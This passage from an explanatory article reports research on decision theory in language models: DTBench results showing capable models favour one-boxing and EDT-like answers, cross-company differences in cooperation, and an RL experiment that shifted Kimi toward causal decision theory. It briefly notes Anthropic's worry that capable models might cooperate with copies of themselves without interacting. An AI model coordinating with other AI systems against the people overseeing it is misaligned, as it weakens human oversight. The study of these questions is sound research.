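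EDT recommends cooperating with both the copy and the stranger, and FDT agrees if the stranger's choice comes from the same decision function. A causal decision theorist would defect against both.

Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. Decision theorists disagree about what rationality requires here, so the instruction doesn't specify which choice a model should make.

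### What models say about Newcomb's problem

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. DTBench, a widely used set of questions, comes from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers that test a model's understanding of decision theory. Another 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld wrote most of them.

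According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models were more likely to take one box if they did better on the questions with correct answers or on general tests of ability. In an informal check in June 2025, every model took one box.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic explains that such models might cooperate with one another even without interacting. This could make some risks worse but also make useful cooperation easier.

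FDT gives the same answer as EDT to nearly all DTBench questions, so the trend doesn't show that capable models accept EDT itself. Mowshowitz's post reports that Opus 4.7 says no when asked whether it endorses EDT. Yudkowsky suggests looking for models that take one box but smoke in the story about the gene, since FDT recommends both. But a member of the DTBench team replies that many defenders of EDT would also smoke in realistic versions of the story. The team also looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements.

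CDT isn't necessarily wrong just because more capable models tend to reject it. If the models had reached this view by reasoning well, their agreement would be some evidence for it, as agreement among philosophers would be, but they may simply have learned it from what people have written. Understanding the theories also doesn't settle which one to accept. Lewis could surely have worked out what EDT recommends in every case, and he still took both boxes. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.7, got nearly all the questions with correct answers right but was far from endorsing every EDT answer.

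Nor can the results of the games decide the matter, since followers of both theories already expect copies that give to end up richer.

### Training a model against itself

A company can change how much its models cooperate without giving them any new argument. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. Cooperation differed by a factor of 48, and the company that made a model best predicted it. Between model generations, cooperation fell 33-fold at OpenAI and rose sevenfold at Google. These games weren't designed to test attitudes toward copies, but they show that it would be unwise to infer what is rational from one generation's behavior.

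*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 stories where it faced another run of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected 16 answers to a story at a time and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

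To see what this does in the token trade, suppose that 8 of the 16 answers give and 8 keep.

Score for giving: (7 × 200 + 8 × 0)/15 = about $93

Score for keeping: (8 × 300 + 7 × 100)/15 = about $207

The training therefore makes keeping more common. The average payoff starts at $150 and falls to $100 once every answer keeps.

After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes 0 times out of 20 before the training and 18 times out of 20 afterward. They chose a simple setup to make the effect easy to see, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But the result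 shows that the way a model's moves are scored can change its stated opinion.

The scoring method compares giving with keeping while holding the other 15 answers fixed, which is how CDT treats the other player's move. A trainer could instead score each probability of giving by the average earnings of two runs that both used it. That average is highest when both always give, as with Hofstadter's superrational players. Such training would reward cooperation and might make a model less sympathetic to CDT.
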